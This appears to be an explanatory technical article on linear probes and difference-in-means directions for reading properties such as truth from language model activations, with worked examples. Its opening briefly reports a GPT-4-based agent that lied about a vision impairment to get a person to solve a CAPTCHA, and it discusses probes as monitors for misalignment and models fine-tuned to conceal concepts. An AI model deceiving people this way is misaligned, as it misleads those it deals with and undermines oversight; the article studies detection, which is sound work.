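# Cheap directions and trained probes in language models: cost, accuracy and what they show about belief

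## Probes, directions and what makes one cheap

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. A probe is a small calculation that uses those values to estimate some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether an email is spam. The probes that take the least work to build are single directions, which a researcher gets by subtracting one average of these values from another. The probes that take the most are classifiers, some of them small neural networks, fitted to thousands of labelled examples.

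People want probes because a model's output can be a poor guide to what the model has computed. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent based on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming a vision impairment. The agent had already written in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. The notes made that lie detectable, but a monitor cannot count on having notes to read or many examples of bad behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer who has thousands of ordinary transcripts and perhaps one to three verified cases of misalignment.

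### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The length of this list is the model's width. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *Whether, Not Which* (2026). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, in one forward pass (a single run of the text through the network). The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so the same sentence produces about 6.6 million numbers.

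Most probes take one list of activations per statement, so researchers have to choose a layer and a way to get a single list from many tokens. Marks and Tegmark use the activation over the punctuation mark that ends the statement, at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, because their experiments suggested that this position carries information about the whole sentence. When they used the last word instead, the strongest pattern in the data sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Tyagi and Heimersheim compare four ways of combining tokens, which are the average, the maximum, the last token alone and a weighted sum. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that the best layer was 14 for a Llama model, 16 for a Mistral and 18 for a Qwen, all of roughly the same size.

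Once we have an activation, scoring it is easy. A direction is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. The score is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. An activation that lies far along the direction gets a high score.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model has a width of two and the direction is (2, 1). The activations in this example are invented.

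| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.0 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | false | (−1.0, 0.5) | −1.5 |

The probe labels a statement true if its score is above a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Here the averages are 1.33 and −0.5, so the threshold is about 0.42. With that threshold, the probe gets three of the five statements right, but wrongly labels the Hanoi statement false and the Chicago statement true. A threshold of 1.0 would have got four right with the same direction.

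### Reading an AUROC

Accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, so many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't need one. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, three true statements and two false ones make six true-false pairs. The true statements about Paris and Lima score above both false ones, while the one about Hanoi scores above the one about Tokyo but below the one about Chicago. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction separates the classes but points the wrong way.

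AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) subtracts the average training activation before scoring and rescales the direction to length one, and neither step can change the AUROC. If new data raised all five scores by 3, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but every statement would score above the old threshold of 0.42 and be classified as true. For monitoring, where false alarms are a problem, Tyagi and Heimersheim also measure the share of positives a probe flags when its threshold is set to flag only one negative in a hundred.

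### What each method consumes

Every method here needs access to the model's internals and a forward pass for each example. This section covers them in order of what else they need, starting with the least demanding.

Label-free directions are computed without examples marked with the right answer. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) take a model's activation for the word "France" alone, subtract the average activation for all the country names under consideration, and use the resulting direction to detect phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This method uses only the class names as input. Other label-free methods start from contrast pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in that one affirms what the other denies.

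The difference-in-means direction is the average activation of one labelled class minus the average of the other, so it needs labels but has no settings to tune. Marks and Tegmark call the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe and describe it as "optimization-free".

Shrinkage LDA (linear discriminant analysis) is still a direct calculation. It starts from the same labels and the same difference, then corrects the difference for how activations vary within each class. This requires estimating the within-class covariance, Σ. At a width of 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand examples, so the method stabilises the raw estimate by pulling it towards a simpler matrix.

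A logistic-regression probe, unlike a difference of means, has to be fitted. An optimiser adjusts 4,096 weights and an offset until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, subject to a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) chooses the strength of that penalty on a separate development set, which requires more labelled examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance for their main results, reasoning that nobody with only a handful of positive examples can spare some for tuning. Fitting takes account of each example individually. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a difference of means depends only on the two class centres, whereas logistic regression can find a better separator when the centres are a poor guide.

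Nonlinear and attention probes use the most resources. Lee and colleagues tested a small neural network with 256 hidden units; at a model width of 4,096, its first layer alone has over a million weights. An attention probe has fewer weights. It learns one vector that sets how much each token counts and another that produces the score, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how to weight the tokens by hand, as with simpler methods. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained theirs for up to 100 passes over the training data.

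### "Training-free" and "label-free"

A training-free method calculates its direction directly, without iterative fitting, while a label-free method finds its direction without any examples marked with the right answer. Difference-in-means is training-free but needs labels, because it subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels but does require training, because an optimiser has to search for a direction along which the two halves of each contrast pair lie far apart.

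| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | class-name direction | difference-in-means, shrinkage LDA |
| Iterative fitting | CCS | logistic regression, neural-network and attention probes |

Papers use "training-free" in two senses. In *IDEEA* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues use it for directions computed directly from a labelled dataset. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) also has the term in its subtitle, and its software agent builds difference-of-means directions from sentence pairs sorted into a positive and a negative class. Lee and colleagues reserve the term for methods that require no labelled data, such as measuring how surprising the model finds a text or asking it how confident it is. Those methods averaged between 0.50 and 0.66 AUROC at detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), against more than 0.95 for the best fitted probes. Their low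 scores don't apply to difference-in-means, since the score along the mean difference alone reached 0.834 in the same experiments. *CLUE* (2025) describes its class averages more awkwardly but less ambiguously, as "a one-time deterministic statistical aggregation over labeled trajectories".

A method may also use labels after it has found a direction. Wang and colleagues fit a linear classifier at every attention head (a component inside a layer) and use its held-out accuracy to decide which heads to steer, so their training-free method includes some training. Saurez and colleagues report that class-name directions sort descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy on LLaMA3-8B, but that figure is for the single best head, and finding that head requires labelled descriptions. A fair comparison of methods includes the labels used to choose a layer or head as well as those used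 to find the direction.

### Two meanings of "structural"

"Structural" means different things when applied to probes and to cheap directions. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used the word for a probe that recovers syntax trees. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the tree puts "chef" one step from "was" and "store" four steps away, although "store" is nearer in the sentence. The probe learns a matrix that transforms the word activations so that squared distances between them approximate these step counts. It is a supervised, trained probe because the step counts come from sentences that humans have parsed, as the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains. For BERT-large, an older language model with a width of 1,024, a full-size matrix has about a million entries. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020),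 in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, describe the gradient descent used to fit it. People who call a cheap direction structural mean that it comes directly from the geometry of the activations, as the line between two class averages does.

A trained probe's results can also depend on its design. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the form of the structural probe and changed only its training objective. Their version recovered more correct tree edges than the original in seven of nine languages, with a gain of 11.1 points in English, but did worse in all nine at ranking the distances between words.

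Such worries led to early attempts to probe without a classifier. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) hid one word from BERT, then hid a second, and used the change in the first word's representation to measure how the two are connected. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped labelled activations into non-overlapping clusters and studied the distances between them. They had found that repeated training runs of one classifier could differ by about 8% in accuracy.

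### Readable, used, believed

A researcher with a good probe score may want to know whether the property can be read from the activations, whether the model uses it, or whether the model believes the statement. A high AUROC on fresh examples is direct evidence only about the first, and even then the researcher needs controls to rule out shortcuts. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe can show that a model encodes something in a form that probe can extract, which is a proxy for what the model has learned. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same caution to both shrinkage LDA and logistic regression, because their directions come from the researcher's labels, while the model chooses between two answers using its own weights.

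Testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt containing the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced selected activations with those from a matching prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Without such a test, an accurate probe can mislead. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) probed models fine-tuned to conceal a particular concept. In some conditions the probes were almost perfect, even though the model's own output layer, applied to the activations, did not rank the concept's word highly. This leaves open whether later layers use the information.

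The choice between a difference of means and a trained linear probe may depend on the question being asked. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) argues that a linear probe gives the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while a difference of means gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

Belief is harder to identify, because a score can track something that only correlates with truth. In Marks and Tegmark's simple statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. Inserting "not" into the same statements changes the correlation to −0.63. A direction that tracked plausible wording could therefore do very well on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a belief. Tyagi and Heimersheim use a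 practical stand-in from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The model first gets a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then gets it again under pressure from a boss who insists on 1905. Tyagi and Heimersheim keep only the questions that the model answered correctly before the pressure began, so they in effect treat the unpressured answer as the belief.

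## Getting a direction from labelled examples

Suppose a researcher has several hundred statements labelled true or false and wants a direction that separates them. She can subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other, or fit a logistic regression. Both methods use the same activations, so in either case she must choose which token and layer to read.

### Collecting the activations

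Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation for a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. To detect a property of a whole statement, it is therefore better to use the activation for a token at or near the end. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses the final token of the prompt for its simplest probes.

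Chat model software wraps each message in formatting markers, so the last token may not be part of the user's text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reads the final token after adding those markers. For one model, it also reports the average score across all tokens in the prompt.

The researcher then runs each statement through the model and saves one activation per statement. For 600 statements and a width of 4,096, this gives a table of about 2.5 million numbers. She keeps some rows for testing, and rows from the same source must all go in either the training set or the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probe every token of a model's written reasoning, so a single question contributes about 185 similar activations. They assign whole questions to five groups and test each group with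 a probe trained on the other four. Otherwise a probe could score well by recognising a chain of reasoning from its training data.

The next step is to centre the activations by subtracting their overall average from each row. This matters for a probe with no offset, such as the ones Marks and Tegmark use, because its threshold is zero and the two classes need to fall on either side of it. If half the statements are true, the overall average lies midway between the class averages. If only a tenth are true, it lies a tenth of the way from the false average to the true one, and a threshold of zero will classify too many false statements as true. Centring doesn't change a logistic regression with a free offset. It also doesn't change the difference between the class averages, because the same amount is subtracted from both.

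### Choosing a layer

The usual way to choose a layer is to build a probe at every layer and compare the probes' AUROCs on held-out examples. Mallen and colleagues had a reason to prefer an earlier layer than the one with the highest score. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on truthful prompts carried over well to the "Bob" prompts in the middle layers, but less predictably in later ones.

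Their rule, the Earliest Informative Layer, takes the first layer that satisfies

AUROC(layer) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5).

Suppose a researcher tests layers 8, 12, 14, 20 and 28 and gets 0.70, 0.86, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.88. The best score is 0.90, so the bar is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule picks layer 14, the earliest layer to reach the bar, although layer 20 scores slightly higher. If no layer qualifies, which can happen only when every layer scores below 0.5, the rule picks the middle layer. The rule uses only examples of the kind the probe was trained on, so a researcher can apply it before seeing any unfamiliar data.

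To get the best accuracy on familiar data, Lee and colleagues instead chose layers by cross-validation. They split the training examples into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, repeating this until every part had been scored. They then kept the five best layers and averaged the probabilities from their probes. This gave an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight and 0.941 for the middle layer. The best layers also tend to be neighbours. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, the procedure chose layers 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93. Missing the best layer by one or two therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, at least on data like this.

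### Subtracting the means

In symbols, the difference-in-means direction is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the true and the false statements.

If the examples come in matched pairs, the average of the pairwise differences gives the same vector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its direction from only 16 pairs of prompts. Pairs whose activations are far apart count for more in this average, so Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, propose rescaling each difference to length one before adding. For example, if the differences for two pairs are (10, 0) and (0, 1), the plain sum is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first axis, while the rescaled sum is (1, 1). Rescaling makes sense if long differences mostly reflect noise, but it discards useful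 information if they come from the clearest examples of the concept.

A threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes works well if the classes are equally common and equally spread out. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps δ fixed and uses logistic regression to fit only the offset. This produces probabilities and requires fitting one number instead of 4,097. How sharply the probabilities rise depends on the length of δ, so a researcher who needs accurate probabilities should fit a scale factor too.

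### Fitting a logistic regression

A logistic-regression probe assigns each activation x a probability of being true:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is the offset. An optimiser looks for the w and b that minimise

average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + (α/2)‖w‖².

The average is called the cross-entropy loss. An example's loss is 0.01 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gives that label a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the average. The last term is the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The fitted weights w are the probe's direction.

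Mehrafarin and Konstas label each activation by whether it leads to the right answer when they copy it into a run where the model has to answer immediately. Most activations don't, so they discard some of the failures at random until the two classes are the same size. They then standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a few coordinates with large values could dominate the fit.

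They choose α from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000 without using the test group. For each value, they train on three of the other four groups and score the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been scored. They then refit on all four groups with the best α. Repeating this for every test group takes up to 165 fits for one task at one layer. The probe's weights apply to standardised activations, so converting them to a direction in the original space requires dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation.

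Papers report the strength of the penalty in different ways, which makes them easy to misread. Many software packages set it with C, which equals 1/(αn) for n training examples, so a small C means a strong penalty. Lee and colleagues use C = 0.001. On TruthfulQA, five-fold cross-validation leaves them roughly 3,300 training examples, so their α is about 0.3. Mallen and colleagues use a fixed L2 penalty of 0.001. If that number is an α in the formula above, their penalty is about 300 times weaker.

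### The ideal direction for Gaussian classes

The two methods generally give different directions, even with unlimited data. To see why, suppose that the activations in each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that the clouds have different centres but the same shape. The within-class covariance, Σ, describes that shape. The log density of class k at a point x is

−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ) + constant.

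Subtract this expression for the false class from the same expression for the true class. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both and cancels, which leaves

log odds that x is true = xᵀ Σ⁻¹δ + constant.

The log odds therefore depend on x only through its score along Σ⁻¹δ, and no other way of ranking the activations can do better. Using this direction is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Logistic regression assumes that the log odds are linear in x, which is true here, so its direction approaches Σ⁻¹δ with ample data and a negligible penalty. Marks and Tegmark prove a version of this result. If the two clouds have different shapes, the squared terms don't cancel and the ideal boundary is curved.

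Multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. If activations vary equally in all directions, the multiplication doesn't change the direction of δ.

### A two-dimensional example

Consider a model with a width of two, where

δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[4, 3], [3, 4]].

The class means differ only in the first coordinate. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3, so they tend to rise and fall together.

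For any direction w, the scores in each class are Gaussian. Their averages differ by w·δ, and their variance is wᵀΣw. The separation, d′, is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

To get the AUROC, pick a true and a false statement at random and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. The result has an average of w·δ and twice the variance of a single score. The chance that it is positive is therefore

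AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

The first direction to try is δ itself, so w = (2, 0). The gap is 2 × 2 = 4 and the variance is 2² × 4 = 16, so the standard deviation is 4 and d′ is 1. The AUROC is Φ(0.707), or about 0.76.

For the LDA direction we need the inverse of Σ. Its determinant is 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7, so

Σ⁻¹ = (1/7) × [[4, −3], [−3, 4]] and Σ⁻¹δ = (1/7) × (8, −6).

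Only the direction matters for AUROC, so we can use (4, −3). The gap is 4 × 2 = 8. The variance is 4² × 4 + 2 × 4 × (−3) × 3 + (−3)² × 4 = 64 − 72 + 36 = 28, which gives a standard deviation of 5.29. So d′ is 1.51 and the AUROC is Φ(1.07), or about 0.86.

The second coordinate contains no information about truth on its own, but it helps to estimate the noise in the first. If the second coordinate is unusually high, the same noise has probably raised the first, so the probe subtracts some of the second from the first. With both directions rescaled to length one, this correction reduces the gap between the classes from 2 to 1.6, but it reduces the standard deviation more, from 2 to 1.06.

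Now suppose the researcher uses both directions on new data where the covariance is −3 instead of 3. The score along δ doesn't depend on the second coordinate, so its AUROC stays the same. For (4, −3), the middle term of the variance changes sign, so the variance becomes 64 + 72 + 36 = 172. The standard deviation is then 13.11, d′ falls to 0.61 and the AUROC is Φ(0.43), or about 0.67.

| | Scoring by δ | Scoring by (4, −3) |
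|---|---|---|
| Gap between class averages | 4 | 8 |
| Variance, covariance +3 | 16 | 28 |
| AUROC, covariance +3 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Variance, covariance −3 | 16 | 172 |
| AUROC, covariance −3 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The correction that helped on the original data now adds noise. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark apply the Σ⁻¹ correction when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and use plain δ otherwise. The example favours δ, though, because only the covariance changes. If the difference between the class averages had also changed, δ would have become less accurate too.

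### Estimating the covariance

In the example we knew Σ, but a researcher has to estimate it. With fewer examples than coordinates, the raw estimate has no inverse, because the sample doesn't vary at all in some directions. Even with more examples, the estimate tends to be too low in the directions with the least variance, which are the ones the inverse magnifies. If the true variance in some direction is 0.1 and the sample gives 0.01, that direction gets ten times the weight it should.

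Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they whitened their activations, rescaling them so that the estimated variance was the same in every direction. Whitening before fitting a penalised logistic regression cut the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790.

Shrinkage LDA mixes the raw estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ(λ) = (1 − λ) × raw estimate + λ × v × I,

where v is the average variance across coordinates and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is ordinary LDA. At λ = 1 the covariance is the same in every direction, so the result is δ. Lee and colleagues use a method from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), which calculates a suitable λ directly from the data, without a grid search.

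In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0.5 halves the covariance from 3 to 1.5 and gives the direction (8, −3). Its AUROC is lower than full LDA's on the original data (0.82 against 0.86) but higher after the covariance changes sign (0.71 against 0.67). Shrinkage is mainly used to handle a noisy estimate, but here it also makes the direction less sensitive to a change in the data. In Lee and colleagues' hallucination experiments, shrinkage LDA closed about 73% of the AUROC gap between δ and logistic regression, so a direct calculation achieved most of the fitted probe's gain.

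### When the classes separate perfectly

The claim that logistic regression approaches Σ⁻¹δ depends on having ample data, but probing studies often have little. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 4,097 points into their two classes with no errors, even if the labels are random. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that labelled activations are often nearly separable.

When a boundary separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because doubling all the weights makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. Marks and Tegmark cite a result by Soudry and colleagues (2018) that this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between itself and the nearest points on either side.

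In an invented example with four activations, the true statements are at (1, 0) and (3, 4) and the false ones are at (−1, 0) and (−3, −4). The class averages are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so δ is (4, 4). The widest-margin boundary depends only on the two nearest points from opposite classes, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so its direction is (1, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, but projecting the activations onto either one ranks both true statements above both false ones.

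An L2 penalty restores a finite solution, but the direction then depends on the penalty's strength. When the penalty is very strong, the weights stay close to zero. From there, the loss falls fastest along π(1 − π)δ, where π is the share of true statements, so a heavily penalised logistic regression points along δ. Standardising the coordinates first divides each coordinate of this direction by its variance. As the penalty weakens, the direction turns towards the widest-margin separator. In the four-point example it turns through the full 45 degrees without changing the training AUROC, so the researcher needs held-out data to choose the penalty strength. *RAPTOR* selects the penalty on validation data separately for every model, layer and concept.

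Two researchers who fit logistic regression to the same activations and labels can therefore get noticeably different directions if one uses a weaker penalty than the other.

### Which direction is closer to the feature

Marks and Tegmark argue that δ can be the better guess at how the model represents truth, even if it classifies less well.

Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions aren't at right angles. If the feature varies between statements but is equally common among true and false ones, it cancels when we subtract the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones. The difference, δ, then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature.

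In the two-dimensional example, truth moves activations along (1, 0). The covariance matrix is what we get if an unrelated feature with a variance of 3 moves activations along (1, 1) and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The LDA direction, rescaled to length one, is (0.8, −0.6). One unit of the unrelated feature changes the score by only 0.2 along this direction, compared with 1 along δ. The LDA direction therefore reduces the unrelated feature's effect, but it isn't the direction in which truth moves activations. When the covariance changes sign, the unrelated feature moves activations along (1, −1) instead, and each unit changes the LDA score by 1.4.

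*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* borrows terms from neuroimaging for this distinction, calling δ a pattern and Σ⁻¹δ a filter. As the noise in different coordinates becomes more correlated, the filter rotates and becomes more accurate, while the pattern does not change.

Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights and patterns of 150 probes across two models. They recovered each probe's pattern by multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations. They measured the similarity of directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The pattern was almost identical to the difference in class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. These cosines are still much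 larger than those of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which are typically about 0.02 in size.

They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different group of questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 for the probe weights on LLaMA and 0.84 on Qwen, against 0.99 for the difference in means. So the difference in means depends much less on which questions are in the training set. But a stable direction can still be wrong. If true statements in a dataset are usually also more familiar, δ will include familiarity however the researcher divides the data.

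The main weakness in the case for δ is that it requires other features to vary independently of the labels, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also assumes. Suppose the unrelated feature in the example averages one unit higher among true statements. Then δ becomes (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), 18 degrees away from the truth direction. LDA can't fix this, because it starts from the same δ. Balanced or matched examples help because they remove differences between the classes other than the one of interest.

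There is also some experimental evidence that the pattern is the better choice when the aim is to identify a feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* defines a family of directions that maximise

R² × V^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the score and the label, V is the variance of the activations along the direction, and γ sets how much variance counts. Setting γ to 0 gives the LDA direction and setting it to 1 gives δ. As γ grows very large, the result approaches the direction of greatest overall variance, whatever the labels.

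The experiment used an image model and bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. The researchers trained classifiers on the model's activations and penalised them for relying on the background, using a different direction from the family each time. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Accuracy was 61% to 63% at γ = 0, rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. This supports δ over the LDA direction for this purpose. But the plateau is broad, and one type of classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than with δ, so δ isn't the only good choice. Marks and Tegmark's own evidence for δ comes from language models, where adding δ to the activations usually changed the model's answers more than adding the logistic-regression direction did.

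### Why a working linear probe implies a difference in means

The two directions can differ, but a linear probe still can't learn anything from data in which δ is zero. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a constant guess does as well as any linear classifier, measured by the average of a convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if all the classes have the same mean. A loss is convex if the loss on an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses.

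If two classes have the same mean, a linear classifier does no better than a constant guess, as measured by average loss under a convex loss function. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss on each class is at least the loss at its average output for that class. Because the classifier is linear, that average output equals its output at the class mean. The class means are equal, so this output is the same for both classes, and guessing it every time gives an average loss no higher than the classifier's.

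The converse follows from adding a small weight vector w to the best constant guess. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, this changes the loss, to first order, by −π(1 − π)(w·δ), where π is the share of true statements. If δ isn't zero, a small step along it lowers the loss, so the constant guess wasn't the best linear classifier.

The theorem helps interpret a result from Lee and colleagues. When they removed δ from their activations, the AUROC of a linear probe for hallucinations fell to 0.499, which they present as confirmation that the mean difference is necessary for detection. The same would happen with any property, because removing δ from the training data makes the class means coincide, and the best logistic regression is then a constant. The result is a useful check on the calculation, but it provides little information about hallucinations in particular.

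In the two-dimensional example, removing δ leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes. If we instead remove the more accurate direction, (4, −3), the class means still differ by (0.72, 0.96), and a score along that difference has an AUROC of 0.63. Marks and Tegmark point out that, for two classes, a projection that removes just one direction must remove δ to eliminate all the linearly available information.

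The theorem covers convex losses, and AUROC isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the two classes have equal means. Suppose every false statement scores 0, while true statements score 1 four times out of five and −4 the rest of the time. Both classes average 0, but a random true statement scores above a random false one 80% of the time. Nonlinear probes can also succeed when the means are equal, for instance if one class is more spread out than the other.

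Therefore, if a linear probe achieves a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess on some population of examples, δ isn't zero there, but it may still make a poor probe. In the two-dimensional example, the correlation between the coordinates within each class is 0.75. If we raise it to 0.99 and change nothing else, the LDA direction becomes (1, −0.99) and its AUROC rises to almost exactly 1, while scoring by δ still gives 0.76.

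## Getting a direction without labels

Difference-in-means and logistic regression both require statements labeled true or false. Sometimes nobody can label the data, because there are too many transcripts to read or the questions are too hard for human experts. A researcher can still get a direction from the model's own words, from its output layer or from pairs of texts with opposite answers. These methods replace the labels with an assumption about how the model represents the property, and they fail when that assumption is wrong.

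### The name of a class

In symbols, the class-name direction that Saurez and colleagues use for country k is

dₖ = (hₖ − h̄) / ‖hₖ − h̄‖.

where hₖ is the activation for the country's name and h̄ is the average over all the names. Subtracting h̄ removes what the names have in common, such as being countries. To classify a phrase, the researcher subtracts h̄ from its activation, takes the dot product with each dₖ and picks the country with the highest score.

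The argument for this method is that many of the steps that use a model's activations are linear, including the last, which scores each possible next token with a dot product. Suppose one of these steps detects France by calculating w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector, and must give the same result whenever the text is about France. Activations for text about France must then all have the same score along w, however much they differ in other directions. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the feature occupies the same subspace in every context, and that the activation for the word "France", the plainest expression of the feature, lies in that subspace.

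The conclusion about the word is weaker because the argument determines only the score along w, and an activation can have the right score while pointing mostly in another direction. In the previous section's terms, w is a filter and the name's activation is at best a pattern.

Their experiments suggest that the linear readout matters. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In the runs where the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, the linear probe also worked.

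The evidence on class names themselves comes from classifying phrases that describe a class without naming it. The last column below gives the accuracy from comparing the probabilities LLaMA3-8B assigns to each class name as a continuation of the prompt.

| Task | Guessing | Class-name directions | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 6 classes | 17% | 84% | 99.7% |
| Countries, 5 classes | 20% | 83% | 79% |
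| Emotions, 6 classes | 17% | 52% | 68% |

The class-name figures are for the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads on each task. There are only 195 country phrases, so sampling error alone is about 3 points per head, and the best of so many heads will probably look better than it is. Saurez and colleagues also left out supervised probes, which they said tend to overfit, so their results don't show that class names work as well as labelled examples. On animals and emotions, asking the model directly worked better than using class names. The method also needs a capable model, since the best head in GPT2-Small reached only 25% on animals and 17% on emotions.

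Some of the error probably arises because long phrases differ from single words in ways unrelated to the classes. If the phrases are shifted from the names by a vector Δ, every phrase's score for class k changes by Δ·dₖ, so some classes are chosen too often. If the classes are equally common, the researcher can remove this bias without labels by subtracting the phrases' own average instead of h̄.

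More basically, the property needs a suitable name. The word "France" has the same topic as a description of France, but a false statement about Chicago is about Chicago, not falsehood. A direction from the word "false" might therefore detect discussion of falsehood and miss false statements that sound ordinary.

### The rows of the output layer

A language model's output layer is a matrix, called the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token. The score for a token is the dot product of its row with the final activation. To see whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", we can therefore use the direction

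w_are − w_is.

This takes one subtraction and needs no examples or forward pass. At the final layer, however, the score along this direction is exactly the difference between the model's logits for the two words, so it adds no information beyond the output.

A fitted probe can find information that this direction misses. *Learning to Read Out* compares the two at 32 points during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. By training step 512, a logistic regression classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the difference between the model's own two output rows still did no better than chance. Rows from other points partway through training were also at chance.

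Using rows from the end of training sometimes improves accuracy. On activations from step 1,000 of the smaller Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from 0.800 to 0.925. It fell to 0.566 when the researchers rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible. A rotation preserves the angles between rows, so the gain depended on the directions of the final rows in activation space.

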